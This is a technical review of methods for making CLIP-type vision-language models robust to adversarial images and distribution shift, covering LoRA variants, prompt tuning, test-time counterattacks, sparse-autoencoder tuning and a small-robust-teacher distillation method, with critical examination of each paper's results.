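Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 1024 × 1024 and the rank is 8, B is 1024 × 8 and A is 8 × 1024. Together they contain 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% of the 1,048,576 in W. B or A normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, BA can be added into W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

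The matrix A reduces each input to eight numbers, and B turns them into a change in the layer's output. Any input x with Ax = 0 produces the same output as before the update, and these inputs form a subspace with at least 1,016 of the input space's 1,024 dimensions. The rank limits the number of directions in which the layer can change, but not the size of the change.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) applies adversarial training to only the LoRA matrices A and B. Unlike ordinary LoRA, its method, AdvLoRA, initialises these matrices by clustering the pretrained weights, with as many clusters as the rank, so that their starting values are related to what the layer already computes. It also learns a factor that controls how strongly the model adapts during training.

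AutoLoRa has a similar name but a different purpose. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, started from the observation that clean and attacked images pull a network's weights in different directions. During ordinary robust fine-tuning, the gradients of the two losses had a low cosine similarity, which made training unstable. They therefore gave the clean images a low-rank branch of their own. With x as the clean image and z as the attacked one, the loss is

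L = λ₁ · CE(y, p_branch(x)) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(y, p(z)) + λ₂ · KL between p(z) and p_branch(x)

Here p comes from the feature extractor with weights W, and p_branch from the same extractor with W + BA. In the first term, W receives no gradient, so clean images train only the branch and the shared classifier. The last term is a form of distillation that uses the branch as a teacher to transfer what it has learned from clean images. The branch is discarded after training.

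The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the branch's accuracy on clean training images. At an accuracy of 80%, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 4.8. Early in training, when accuracy is low, the loss mostly trains the branch, and later it mostly trains the extractor to resist attacks.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two ResNets that had already been through adversarial training on ImageNet. Averaged over six tuning tasks, the smaller network's results under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 were:

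| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robust fine-tuning | 57.5% | 25.7% |
| TWINS, an earlier method | 60.5% | 26.3% |
| AutoLoRa | 59.8% | 27.5% |

AutoLoRa gains about a point of robust accuracy over TWINS and loses slightly less than that on clean images. TWINS also requires a search for training settings on each task, which AutoLoRa avoids. Adversarial training still changes every weight of the extractor, so AutoLoRa is not a partial update. The low-rank matrices add under 5% more parameters during training and serve only to separate the two objectives. The tests cover only the tuning tasks, so they don't measure zero-shot ability.

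### Learned prompts and tokens

CLIP's text encoder receives each word as one or more vectors. Prompt tuning replaces part of a template such as "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and keeps both encoders frozen. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these vectors on attacked images, shifting the class text embeddings so that attacked images still match the right class.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, found that the wording of a prompt affects both attack and defence. With a budget of 4/255, adding a single learned word (a few hundred numbers) improved accuracy by 13% and robustness by 8.5% on average over hand-written prompts. Their most effective setting raised the gains to 26.4% and 16.7%. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where only a few labelled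 images are available.

A prompt tuned on one set of classes may not suit another. Xing and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on test-time defence, argue that prompt tuning overfits to its training data and generalises less well to other distributions, clean or attacked. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) tries to reduce this overfitting by learning prompts for both images and texts and adding a consistency term that draws on the frozen original CLIP. PMG-AFT and FARE also use the frozen original, but they train far more parameters. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds learned tokens to a vision transformer and uses no text.

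Another way around overfitting is to tune the prompt separately for each test image, without any labels. R-TPT does this by making CLIP's predictions for altered copies of the image more confident. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested it on ten datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32. Under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, R-TPT raised average accuracy from 0.0% to 37.5%. It also raised average clean accuracy from 58.9% to 59.3%. Robust accuracy was 78.0% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, but only 5.2% on satellite images. R-TPT took 6.73 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for plain CLIP.

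These robust accuracies are for an attacker who has CLIP's weights but ignores the prompt tuning. Some work on adversarial prompt tuning similarly assumes that the attacker can see the model but not the user's prompt. A private system may realistically be able to keep its prompt secret, but the defence then depends partly on that secrecy.

### Counterattacks at test time

Xing and colleagues' defence leaves the model and the prompt unchanged and alters each incoming image. It relies on a property that they call false stability. For a small random noise n, they measure how far an image's embedding moves relative to its length:

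τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Adding small random noise to an attacked image moves its embedding unusually little. The proposed explanation is that PGD pushes an image along the few directions to which the embedding responds most strongly, and random noise rarely points in those directions. The attacked image therefore seems to stay in a region that small noise can't move it out of.

The counterattack tries to push it out:

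1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and stop, keeping only the noise.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that maximise the distance ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ within the same budget.
4. Average the perturbations from all stages, with about 87% of the weight on the last one, and classify the result.

The procedure needs no label because it only moves the image away from its original position. The risk is that it also moves clean images.

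The counterattack raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% against ten steps of PGD at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. About 3 points of the gain come from the tumour dataset PCAM, where the defended model performs at chance. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell much more, from 59.7% to 49.4%. A simpler defence, which averages predictions over nine flipped and cropped copies of the image, reached 33.3% under attack with no loss of clean accuracy, but its results varied widely between runs.

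At 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps and got 20.6% robust and 56.0% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.0%.

These gains are fragile. When Kim and Um repeated the test at 4/255 with 100 steps of PGD instead of ten, the counterattack's robust accuracy averaged 6.8% on the nine datasets that both papers used, compared with 16.7% in the original results. The longer attack may not explain the whole drop, because Kim and Um may well have tested the weaker, two-step version of the defence. They used the default settings, and their clean accuracy on pet breeds was 81.9%, which is close to Xing and colleagues' figure for two counterattack steps (83.4%) and far from their figure for five (64.7%).

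Kim and Um's own method, MAC, counterattacks two versions of each image, the original and a slightly altered copy, and averages the predictions. It estimates how badly each version is corrupted from the distance d that its embedding moves under blur, noise, small rotations and colour changes, and scales the counterattack by

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7)/0.01))

They describe this as soft weighting, but w climbs from 5% to 95% as d goes from 0.67 to 0.73, so it is close to a switch. The test also reverses the earlier one, since here a large movement signals an attack. Both can be right, because Xing and colleagues found that attacked images are stable under small noise but unstable under larger noise.

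| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Attack designed for MAC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Xing and colleagues' counterattack | 56.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 0.08 |
| R-TPT | 59.3% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 6.73 |
| MAC | 58.7% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 17.5% | 0.14 |

In the PGD column, the attacker optimises against plain CLIP, without the defence. MAC still scores 47.4% under AutoAttack, but Kim and Um measured 17.5% when the attack followed the gradient through MAC's own steps, so a strong standard attack isn't enough to test this kind of defence. R-TPT scores 36.2% under the attack that follows MAC's gradient, but that doesn't make it the safer choice, because that attack was designed to break MAC.

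Xing and colleagues describe an attack designed to get around their own defence by including an approximation of the counterattack in the attacker's objective, but they don't report accuracy under it. They acknowledge that such attacks have bypassed earlier test-time defences. Until someone runs such an attack, the 39.2% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and it can't be compared with the robust accuracy of an adversarially fine-tuned model attacked directly.

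A two-step counterattack runs the image encoder forwards and backwards twice before the final prediction, so it needs several times the computation of plain CLIP. The timings of 0.06 and 0.08 seconds probably understate this difference because they include fixed overhead such as loading images.

### Does changing fewer parameters mean forgetting less?

Xia's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is the best support for the idea, as LoRA kept far more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on three of four tasks at similar tuning accuracy. But the number of parameters changed doesn't determine how much the model's output changes. In a layer whose weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, a rank-one update can change only the top-left entry, from 1 to 0, and delete the first feature for every later layer. Changing all four entries by at most 0.01 would move the layer's output by no more than 0.02 for any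 input of length 1.

Sparse-autoencoder tuning, which Morelli and colleagues published in May 2026, is an example of the second kind. It may look like a partial update, since it restricts which features can change, but it trains the whole image encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding r as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

s = TopK(W_e r), r ≈ W_d s

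TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Many of the resulting features correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the original CLIP's embeddings, freeze it, and add two penalties to the usual fine-tuning loss. With Δr and Δs as the changes in an image's embedding and features, and p as the size of the dictionary, the penalties are

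‖Δr − W_d Δs‖² and (1/p) · Σ |sₖ| over features k that were inactive in the original

The first penalty applies to changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalises switching on new features but allows the model to reweight old ones. Suppose a fire truck originally activates "red paint" at 0.9 and "ladder" at 0.3, and CLIP misclassifies it as a pickup truck. Fine-tuning can raise "ladder" to 0.9 and lower "red paint" to 0.4 without increasing the second penalty. Activating "foliage", which was originally inactive, at 0.4 would add 0.4/p to that penalty.

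After tuning on ImageNet, 78% of the original model's active features remained active, compared with 19% after ordinary full fine-tuning and 43% after weight averaging. The tuned encoders were also tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10 with CLIP's original text classifier. The table compares those results with the counterattack's at 4/255.

| Method | Share of encoder weights trained | Clean accuracy, before and after |
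|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All | 86.7% → 83.1% (four other datasets) |
| Sparse-autoencoder tuning | All | 86.7% → 87.8% (four other datasets) |
| Counterattack, five steps | None | 59.7% → 34.0% (ImageNet) |

These results are enough to reject the number of updated parameters as a measure of forgetting, even though the datasets differ and the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. The method that changes no weights does the most damage, while one that can change all of them does none. Updating only part of a model can also cause considerable forgetting. When Tran and colleagues trained 15% of a CLIP model's parameters, it lost 3.5 points of zero-shot accuracy.

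The autoencoder itself contributes little to the result. On the four ImageNet shifts, it scored 0.1 points higher than Morelli and colleagues' plain squared penalty on the embedding, a difference equal to its standard deviation between runs. It helped more on iWildCam, the wildlife photographs on which the original CLIP is weak. It scored 38.1 under shift, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, though its score varied by 1.6 between runs. Its clearer advantage is that researchers can inspect which features changed. The experiments tested only distribution shift, so they don't show whether the same penalties would work in adversarial fine-tuning.

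### Where small updates run out of room

A learned text prompt can't fix an image embedding that an attack has changed. Suppose an attacker can alter a dog photograph until its embedding equals that of an unaltered cat photograph. Any choice of text embeddings then gives both images the same label, so at least one label is wrong. This holds however many words the prompt learns, and for any new classifier on the same features. Prompt tuning can help only where the encoder still separates the classes under attack, so it works better alongside a robust encoder than in place of one.

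Low-rank updates on the image side are also limited, but less strictly. A rank-8 update can't change how its own layer responds to a disturbance that A maps to zero, and an attacker may use different directions for different images. Updates in other layers can compensate, so this doesn't prove that LoRA must fail, but it suggests that robustness may need a higher rank than ordinary classification does. In Xia's traffic-sign runs, which involved no attacker, LoRA forgot less but also learned much less. Visual prompt tuning, which trains only tokens added to the image encoder's input, also does poorly in later experiments with small robust teachers.

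Robustness also depends on the starting model, not only on how many weights can change. Xu and colleagues compared starting models with and without adversarial pretraining, using AutoLoRa, which can change every weight of the extractor. On CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 27.2% from an ordinary starting model and 32.7% from a robust one. On a texture dataset with 2,760 training images, accuracy was 9.6% from the ordinary model and 27.3% from the robust one. With so little data, most of the robustness came from adversarial pretraining, and being able to change every weight did not make up for starting without it.

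Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, drew a similar lesson at a much larger scale. They trained a CLIP-type model from scratch on attacked web images, and report that its robustness on ImageNet exceeds that of the previous best models by about 20%, with stronger zero-shot recognition as well. The main difference from TeCoA and FARE, which already update the whole image encoder, is the amount of adversarial training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of updating more parameters. Few users of a pretrained model could afford to repeat that training.

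## A small robust teacher for a large model: how the method works

Making a small model robust takes far less computation than retraining a large one, so it would be convenient if the small model could then teach the large one. Jain, Behl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Robustify Pre-Trained Models*, propose a way to do this:

1. Train a small image classifier on distorted pictures until it copes well with distribution shift.
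2. Freeze most of the large model, give it three output heads, and train only its top part. The small classifier acts as teacher for distorted images, and a copy of the original large model acts as teacher for clean ones.
3. At test time, choose one of two heads for each image.

The method is aimed at distribution shift. Training does not include adversarial attacks, so there is little reason to expect the method to help against adversarial perturbations.

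### Making the teacher robust

Training on one kind of distortion mostly helps with that kind, and a network trained on one type of blur can still fail on another. Jain and colleagues therefore train the teacher with AugMix and DeepAugment, two techniques that produce a wide variety of distortions.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) alters each image with simple operations such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It applies three random chains of one to three operations separately to the original image. It then averages the three results with random weights that add up to 1 and blends that average with the original in a random proportion.

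Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 100, and the three chains change it to 140, 60 and 120. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 112. If the original makes up 40% of the final blend, the pixel ends at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 112 = 107.2. A long chain of operations can make an image look unnatural, but blending in the original keeps the result close to it.

AugMix also adds a loss for inconsistent predictions. With p₀ as the prediction for the original image, p₁ and p₂ as those for two altered versions, and M as the average of all three, the loss is

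JS = ⅓ · [ KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) ]

The loss is zero when the three predictions agree. In one test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mixing alone reduced a network's error from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the loss reduced it to 11.2%. The network was not trained on the test corruptions, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with them, including noise, blur, and changes in contrast and brightness.

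Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in the same paper as ImageNet-R. They pass each training image through a network that outputs another image, using two such networks, one built to sharpen low-resolution pictures and one to compress pictures. They deliberately damage the network as it processes the image, for example by flipping the sign of its weights, setting some to zero, or randomly dropping some of its internal signals. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that rotating or shifting the image could not produce. They save these images as two extra copies of the training set and train on them along with the clean images.

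The details of the damaged network matter surprisingly little. An untrained network with random weights, resampled for each batch, did about as well as the two trained ones. The two techniques also work better together than separately, as these error rates for a ResNet-50 show:

| Training | Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R, same classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
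| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| Both | 8.0% | 53.2% |

The gains depend on the type of shift. Using both techniques raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%. On photographs of shopfronts, a classifier trained on North American images made about twice as many errors in France, whichever augmentation Hendrycks and colleagues used. These techniques mainly help with changes in texture and fine image detail, so a teacher trained with them probably won't do much to help a large model handle images from unfamiliar places.

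### Three heads on one backbone

Jain and colleagues divide the large model M into three consecutive parts:

M = M_h ∘ M_s ∘ M_b

The backbone M_b receives the image and contains most of the layers, all of them frozen. Its output goes to the shared section M_s, which training can change, and from there to the prediction head M_h. They then attach two more heads to the shared section, which gives three in total:

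- The clean head learns only from clean images.
- The "unclean" head learns only from augmented images, meaning those altered by AugMix and DeepAugment.
- The combined head learns from both. It never makes the final prediction and serves only to help choose between the other two.

This is a small partial update. For CLIP ViT-L/14, Jain and colleagues train 5.6 million of 450 million parameters, and the heads account for a fifth of those 5.6 million.

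AutoLoRa also gives clean images their own branch, but discards it after training. Here both heads remain, so the model doesn't need one compromise for all images. The separation is incomplete because every training image changes the shared section. Augmented images never change the clean head itself, but the features it receives still differ from those the original head received.

### Two teachers and their losses

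Each training image has a label y and comes from either the clean or the augmented set. Write q_c, q_u and q_m for the predictions of the clean, unclean and combined heads. Write t₀ for the prediction of the original model's copy, and t_r for that of the small robust teacher. With D as the distillation loss, the losses for a clean and an augmented image are

L_clean = CE(y, q_c) + D(t₀, q_c) + CE(y, q_m) + D(t₀, q_m)

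L_aug = CE(y, q_u) + D(t_r, q_u) + CE(y, q_m) + D(t_r, q_m)

| Image | Teacher | Parts that the image updates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Copy of the original large model | Shared section, clean head, combined head |
| Augmented | Small robust model | Shared section, unclean head, combined head |

Jain and colleagues combine these losses as L = β · L_clean + (1 − β) · L_aug, where β is 1 for a clean image and 0 for an augmented one. In practice, the mix of clean and augmented images in the training data, not β, determines how much clean accuracy counts relative to robustness.

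The formulas above involve some interpretation. Jain and colleagues use one symbol for both teachers and say explicitly only that the clean head learns from a copy of the original model. In the simpler, single-head version they describe for comparison, the original model teaches on clean images and the small model teaches on augmented ones. The combined head's teacher presumably switches in the same way.

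Distillation normally transfers knowledge from a large model to a small one, as in the work that Jain and colleagues cite for their loss. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network on handwritten digits randomly shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also matched the large network's softened outputs. The small network was not trained on shifted digits, so some of what the large network had learned from the shifts must have passed through its outputs. This is encouraging for transferring robustness, but it doesn't show that a small model can transfer robustness to a larger one.

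The balance between label and teacher matters more when the teacher is weak. At a temperature of 1, with λ as the teacher's weight, the loss is lowest when the student's prediction is

q = (1 − λ) · y + λ · t

The small teacher might wrongly predict 35% dog, 60% cat and 5% truck for a distorted photograph of a dog. With λ = 0.5, the student's target is 67.5% dog and 30% cat, so the label corrects the teacher's mistake. With λ = 0.9, the target is 41.5% dog and 54% cat, so the student learns the mistake. Jain and colleagues describe a weighted combination of the two losses but don't give the weights or the temperature. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher's predictions, which would be riskier with a small teacher.

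### Choosing a head for each image

Users don't normally know whether an image is clean or shifted, so the method has to select the head automatically. Picking the more confident head can fail, because a network can give a class a very high probability even for an image unlike anything in its training data.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed a better measure of confidence for networks trained with dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step and is usually switched off for testing. The method leaves it on and runs the same input through the network several times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so the outputs vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

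Suppose four passes over an unfamiliar image give "dog" raw-score leads over "cat" of 20, −10, 30 and 0. The average lead is 10, which a softmax turns into a 99.995% probability of "dog". Applying the softmax to each pass separately gives probabilities of about 100%, 0%, 100% and 50%. Their average is 62.5%, and their standard deviation of 41 points shows that the results vary widely between passes.

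Jain and colleagues train with a dropout rate of 0.25 and draw ten samples per head at test time. They apply dropout only in the part of the model they tune, so the frozen backbone needs to process each image just once.

Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a head can fail completely on a noisy image and still give nearly the same wrong answer in every pass. Jain and colleagues therefore multiply each head's uncertainty U by its disagreement with the combined head, and choose the head with the smaller product:

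chosen head = the k in {clean, unclean} with the smallest U_k · KL( q_m ‖ q_k )

The combined head is a reasonable reference because it has learned from both kinds of image. Here is an invented example for a noisy photograph of a dog:

| Head | Dog | Cat | Truck | Uncertainty | KL from combined head | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 60% | 30% | 10% | | | |
| Clean | 14% | 14% | 72% | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
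| Unclean | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The clean head has lower uncertainty, so selecting by uncertainty alone would choose it and give the answer "truck". But the clean head's large disagreement with the combined head outweighs its lower uncertainty, so the rule selects the unclean head, which correctly predicts "dog".

Uncertainty can also correct the KL term. On a clean photograph, both heads may be close to the combined head, with divergences of 0.06 for the clean head and 0.05 for the unclean one. Using the KL term alone would select the unclean head. If the uncertainties are 0.01 and 0.04, the products of divergence and uncertainty are 0.0006 and 0.002, so the clean head is selected.

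Multiplying the two terms requires no threshold or extra setting to balance them, but either term can dominate the product. In the noisy example, if the clean head's uncertainty had been 0.005 instead of 0.02, its product would have been 0.0045, and the rule would have chosen "truck". So the KL term protects less against a wrong head the more confident that head is. A head that exactly matches the combined head gets a product of zero, however uncertain it is.

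### The zero-shot version

With an ordinary classification head, the tuned model can only choose among the classes in its tuning data. To let CLIP still work with any list of classes, Jain and colleagues replace the classifier's outputs with the dot products between the image embedding and each class's text embedding, in both the label loss and the distillation loss. They don't explain how the three heads fit into this version, but presumably each produces its own image embedding and compares it with the same text embeddings.

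The small teacher in this version is still an ordinary image classifier, with no text encoder. It can give probabilities only for the ImageNet classes it was trained on, so it provides no direct information about how one flower species differs from another. Any gain in robustness on other classes has to come from changes in the image embedding that happen to help there too. AGFT and PMG-AFT, which also match predictions over a fixed list of classes, have the same limitation.

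Jain and colleagues' formula for these scores also leaves out CLIP's scale factor. Suppose the teacher's similarities for dog, cat and truck are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.19, and the student swaps the first two. With CLIP's usual scale of 100, the KL divergence between their predictions is 2.7. Without the scale, it is 0.0003, so the distillation loss would have almost no effect compared with the label loss. Jain and colleagues probably kept the scale in their code, but anyone reimplementing the method from the formula could easily leave it out.

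### What the description leaves open

The largest gap concerns transfer learning. Jain and colleagues claim that the method preserves the original model's usefulness for new tasks. But the tuned model has several sets of features on which a new classifier could be trained, and they don't say which they used:

- Features from the frozen backbone are the same as before tuning. Preserving them is guaranteed, and a test on them would say nothing about the method.
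- Features from the shared section have changed under the influence of both clean and augmented images. If these still work well on new tasks, the result is informative.
- Features from inside the clean or unclean head depend on which head is in use. If the selection rule switched heads from one image to the next, a new classifier would receive a mixture of two kinds of features.

In an ablation in the supplement, Jain and colleagues changed the selection rule and accuracy on the new tasks stayed exactly the same, so the rule probably played no part in the transfer tests. When they removed distillation from the training, accuracy changed by 0.1 to 0.2 points. That would suggest the tests used features from a part of the model that training can alter, such as the shared section or the clean head, but differences this small could also come from retraining the new classifier.

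Jain and colleagues also don't explain how they calculate the single uncertainty value used in the selection rule. With 1,000 classes, ten passes give 1,000 standard deviations, one for each class, and the method of reducing them to one number can change which head looks more certain. Suppose two heads both predict "dog". The first has standard deviations of 0.06 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.01 for truck, and the second has 0.05 for every class. Using only the predicted class makes the second head look more certain, but averaging over the classes favors the first, with 0.04 against 0.05.

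The size of the tuned section is puzzling too. Jain and colleagues describe it as a few encoder layers followed by the heads. But one layer of a ViT-L has about 12 × 1,024² = 12.6 million parameters, more than twice the 5.6 million they report training. Either they trained only part of a layer, or the count leaves something out. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which, because the clean and augmented images compete in the shared section.

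### When neither head suits the image

The selection rule always picks one of the two heads, and Jain and colleagues set no limit above which the user should distrust both answers. This matters for images that resemble neither the clean nor the augmented training data, such as images of a class the model has never seen.

The shared backbone makes such failures hard to detect. Suppose fog changes a photograph of a dog so much that the frozen layers produce the features of a truck. All three heads receive those features, and each may predict "truck" with high confidence. The KL divergences and the uncertainties are then all small, so the image looks easy. Dropout can't expose the error either, since it acts only above the backbone. Gal and Ghahramani's theory assumes dropout before every layer with weights, so here it can at best describe uncertainty about the tuned part of the model.

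Even dropout throughout a network gives limited protection. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on Not-MNIST, a dataset of letters. Most of the methods they compared gave confident but wrong predictions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, confidence also matched accuracy less closely as the corruption grew. Dropout usually did better than plain softmax confidence, but averaging several independently trained networks held up best under strong shifts. Jain and colleagues' three heads are not independent in this sense because they share almost all their layers.

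Uncertainty also rises more in some architectures than in others. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares object detectors on photographs and on images in other styles. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by about 76%, and the entropy of its predictions nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETR's score fell by 69%, but its entropy hardly changed. A selection rule based on uncertainty could therefore work well for models like Faster R-CNN but detect almost none of the failures in models like RT-DETR, so it needs testing on each large model.

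## A small robust teacher for a large model: what the experiments show

Before testing their method, Jain and colleagues evaluated existing models on ImageNet-C's corrupted images. CLIP models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers started from different accuracies, but all fell to similar levels at the highest corruption severity. CLIP's advantage is therefore much smaller on corrupted images than on sketches or unusual viewpoints, so a small robust teacher could still help.

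### The main test

The student was CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336 × 336 pixel inputs and about 450 million parameters. The teacher was a ViT-B/16 image classifier, about a fifth of that size. Jain's group tuned the student on ImageNet and tested it on six distribution-shifted datasets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Average of six shifts | Training cost per image |
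|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 76.2% | 60.6% | 71.7% | |
| Linear probe | 85.4% | 57.9% | 69.5% | 320 ms |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.1% | 52.1% | 65.8% | 2,500 ms |
| Visual prompt tuning | 85.8% | 52.6% | 65.5% | 500 ms |
| WiSE-FT, classifier only | 85.1% | 62.1% | 72.9% | 570 ms |
| WiSE-FT, encoder and classifier | 86.9% | 62.9% | 75.0% | 3,950 ms |
| Small robust teacher | 85.4% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 750 ms |

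The original model's six entries average 71.2%, not the reported 71.7%, so the method improves on the original by 4.5 points instead of 3.9.

The method's lead over WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, is only 0.6 points. More than half of it comes from ImageNet-C, where the method is 2.0 points ahead. It also leads on ObjectNet (by 1.1), ImageNet-Sketch (0.8) and ImageNet-A (0.3), but trails on ImageNet-R (0.2) and ImageNet-V2 (0.4). Without ImageNet-C, the method averages 77.8% and WiSE-FT 77.5%. On ImageNet itself, WiSE-FT is 1.5 points more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues rank methods by the mean of ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift, and by that measure WiSE-FT would come first, with 81.0 against 80.5.

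The baselines look sound. The fully fine-tuned model is within 0.2 points of Wortsman and colleagues' own result on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts both groups tested. The WiSE-FT row is close to the best that weight averaging can do, because it nearly matches results for which Wortsman's group picked the best mixing coefficient separately for each test set, which a real user can't do. With the default coefficient of 0.5, WiSE-FT averaged 76.9% on the five natural shifts, so the method's lead there would be 0.9 points instead of 0.3.

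The small-teacher method trains on images altered by AugMix and DeepAugment, whereas the WiSE-FT baseline seems to have used ordinary ImageNet images, since its results closely match those from 2021. Fine-tuning on the altered images and then averaging the weights might close some of the gap on ImageNet-C. The experiments don't include this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 2-point lead depends on having a teacher.

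### Accuracy on new tasks

The method has a clearer advantage in transfer learning. After tuning each model on ImageNet, Jain and colleagues measured how well it served as a starting point for five other datasets:

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet | Flowers | Places | iNaturalist | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 98.8% | 74.9% | 68.2% | 82.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | 97.6% | 72.1% | 65.7% | 78.9% |
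| WiSE-FT, classifier only | 85.1% | 98.4% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 81.1% |
| WiSE-FT, encoder and classifier | 83.4% | 97.4% | 72.9% | 66.3% | 80.2% |
| Small robust teacher | 85.2% | 98.7% | 74.7% | 68.2% | 82.1% |

The method loses less than 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.8 for WiSE-FT and 2.3 for full fine-tuning. In the supplement, Jain and colleagues plot similar results for car models, aircraft and CIFAR-100.

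The classifier-only row shows roughly how precise these figures are. That version of WiSE-FT leaves the encoder unchanged, so a new classifier trained on its features should do exactly as well as one trained on the original's. Yet its scores are lower on every dataset, by up to 1.1 points. Either the transfer results vary by about a point from run to run, or this baseline changed more than the classifier. Averaging the whole model loses 1.4 to 2.0 points, which is still a larger drop.

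Preserving transfer accuracy is most useful when a single model has to handle both ImageNet-type images and new tasks. Someone who has kept the original weights can always train a new classifier on those instead, without losing any transfer accuracy.

### What the training cost covers

The method takes 750 ms per image, less than a fifth of the 3,950 ms that Jain's group report for WiSE-FT, but the size of this advantage is uncertain. They report 2,500 ms for full fine-tuning and don't explain the difference. WiSE-FT adds only the averaging of two sets of weights, which takes very little time compared with training, and Wortsman and colleagues state that it adds no computation to fine-tuning. If WiSE-FT took 2,500 ms, the method would be 3.3 times as fast instead of 5.3.

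Jain and colleagues also don't say whether the 750 ms includes the time spent making the teacher robust, which they do by fine-tuning the whole network on augmented images. Several students can share one teacher, but a user with one large model to tune would spend all of that time on a single student.

It is also unclear whether the figures cover one pass over an image or the whole training run, though the whole run is more likely. At 750 ms per pass, 500 passes over a million images would take about 12 years on one processor. According to the supplement, tuning lasts 500 epochs on half of the augmented data, whereas WiSE-FT typically needs ten epochs of fine-tuning. If the figures did cover a single pass, tuning would take 375 seconds per image, more than nine times as long as WiSE-FT's ten epochs at 3,950 ms. Anyone choosing between the methods by training time would need to time both.

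At test time the extra heads add about 3% to the computation, from 81.2 to 83.7 billion operations per image. WiSE-FT adds nothing.

### Which parts of the method matter

Jain and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the same student and teacher as in the main test. This table combines those results with the main paper's results for simpler versions of the method.

| Version | ImageNet | Average of six shifts |
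|---|---|---|
| One head, small teacher only | 84.7% | 71.9% |
| One head, both teachers | 85.1% | 73.5% |
| Three heads, no teacher | 84.9% | 73.1% |
| Full training, more confident head | 84.2% | 73.7% |
| Full training, head chosen by KL term alone | 83.9% | 73.7% |
| Full training, head chosen by uncertainty alone | 84.7% | 74.7% |
| Full method | 85.4% | 75.6% |

The descriptions in the first two rows involve some interpretation, because the names in the paper's table don't match those in its text.

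Distillation adds 2.5 points to the version with three heads, and the three heads add about 2 points to the version with two teachers. Without either component, the method would score lower than WiSE-FT.

The 2.5 points can't all be credited to the small teacher, because this test removed both teachers at once, including the frozen copy of the original CLIP. Distillation raised accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet-C, but it also added 2.6 on ImageNet-A and 2.9 on ObjectNet. The small teacher's training is unlikely to explain the gain on ImageNet-A, since AugMix and DeepAugment did little to improve a ResNet-50's accuracy there. The copy of the original CLIP, which gets 77.2% on ImageNet-A, is a more likely source. Removing only the small teacher would show how much it contributes, but the published ablations don't include that test.

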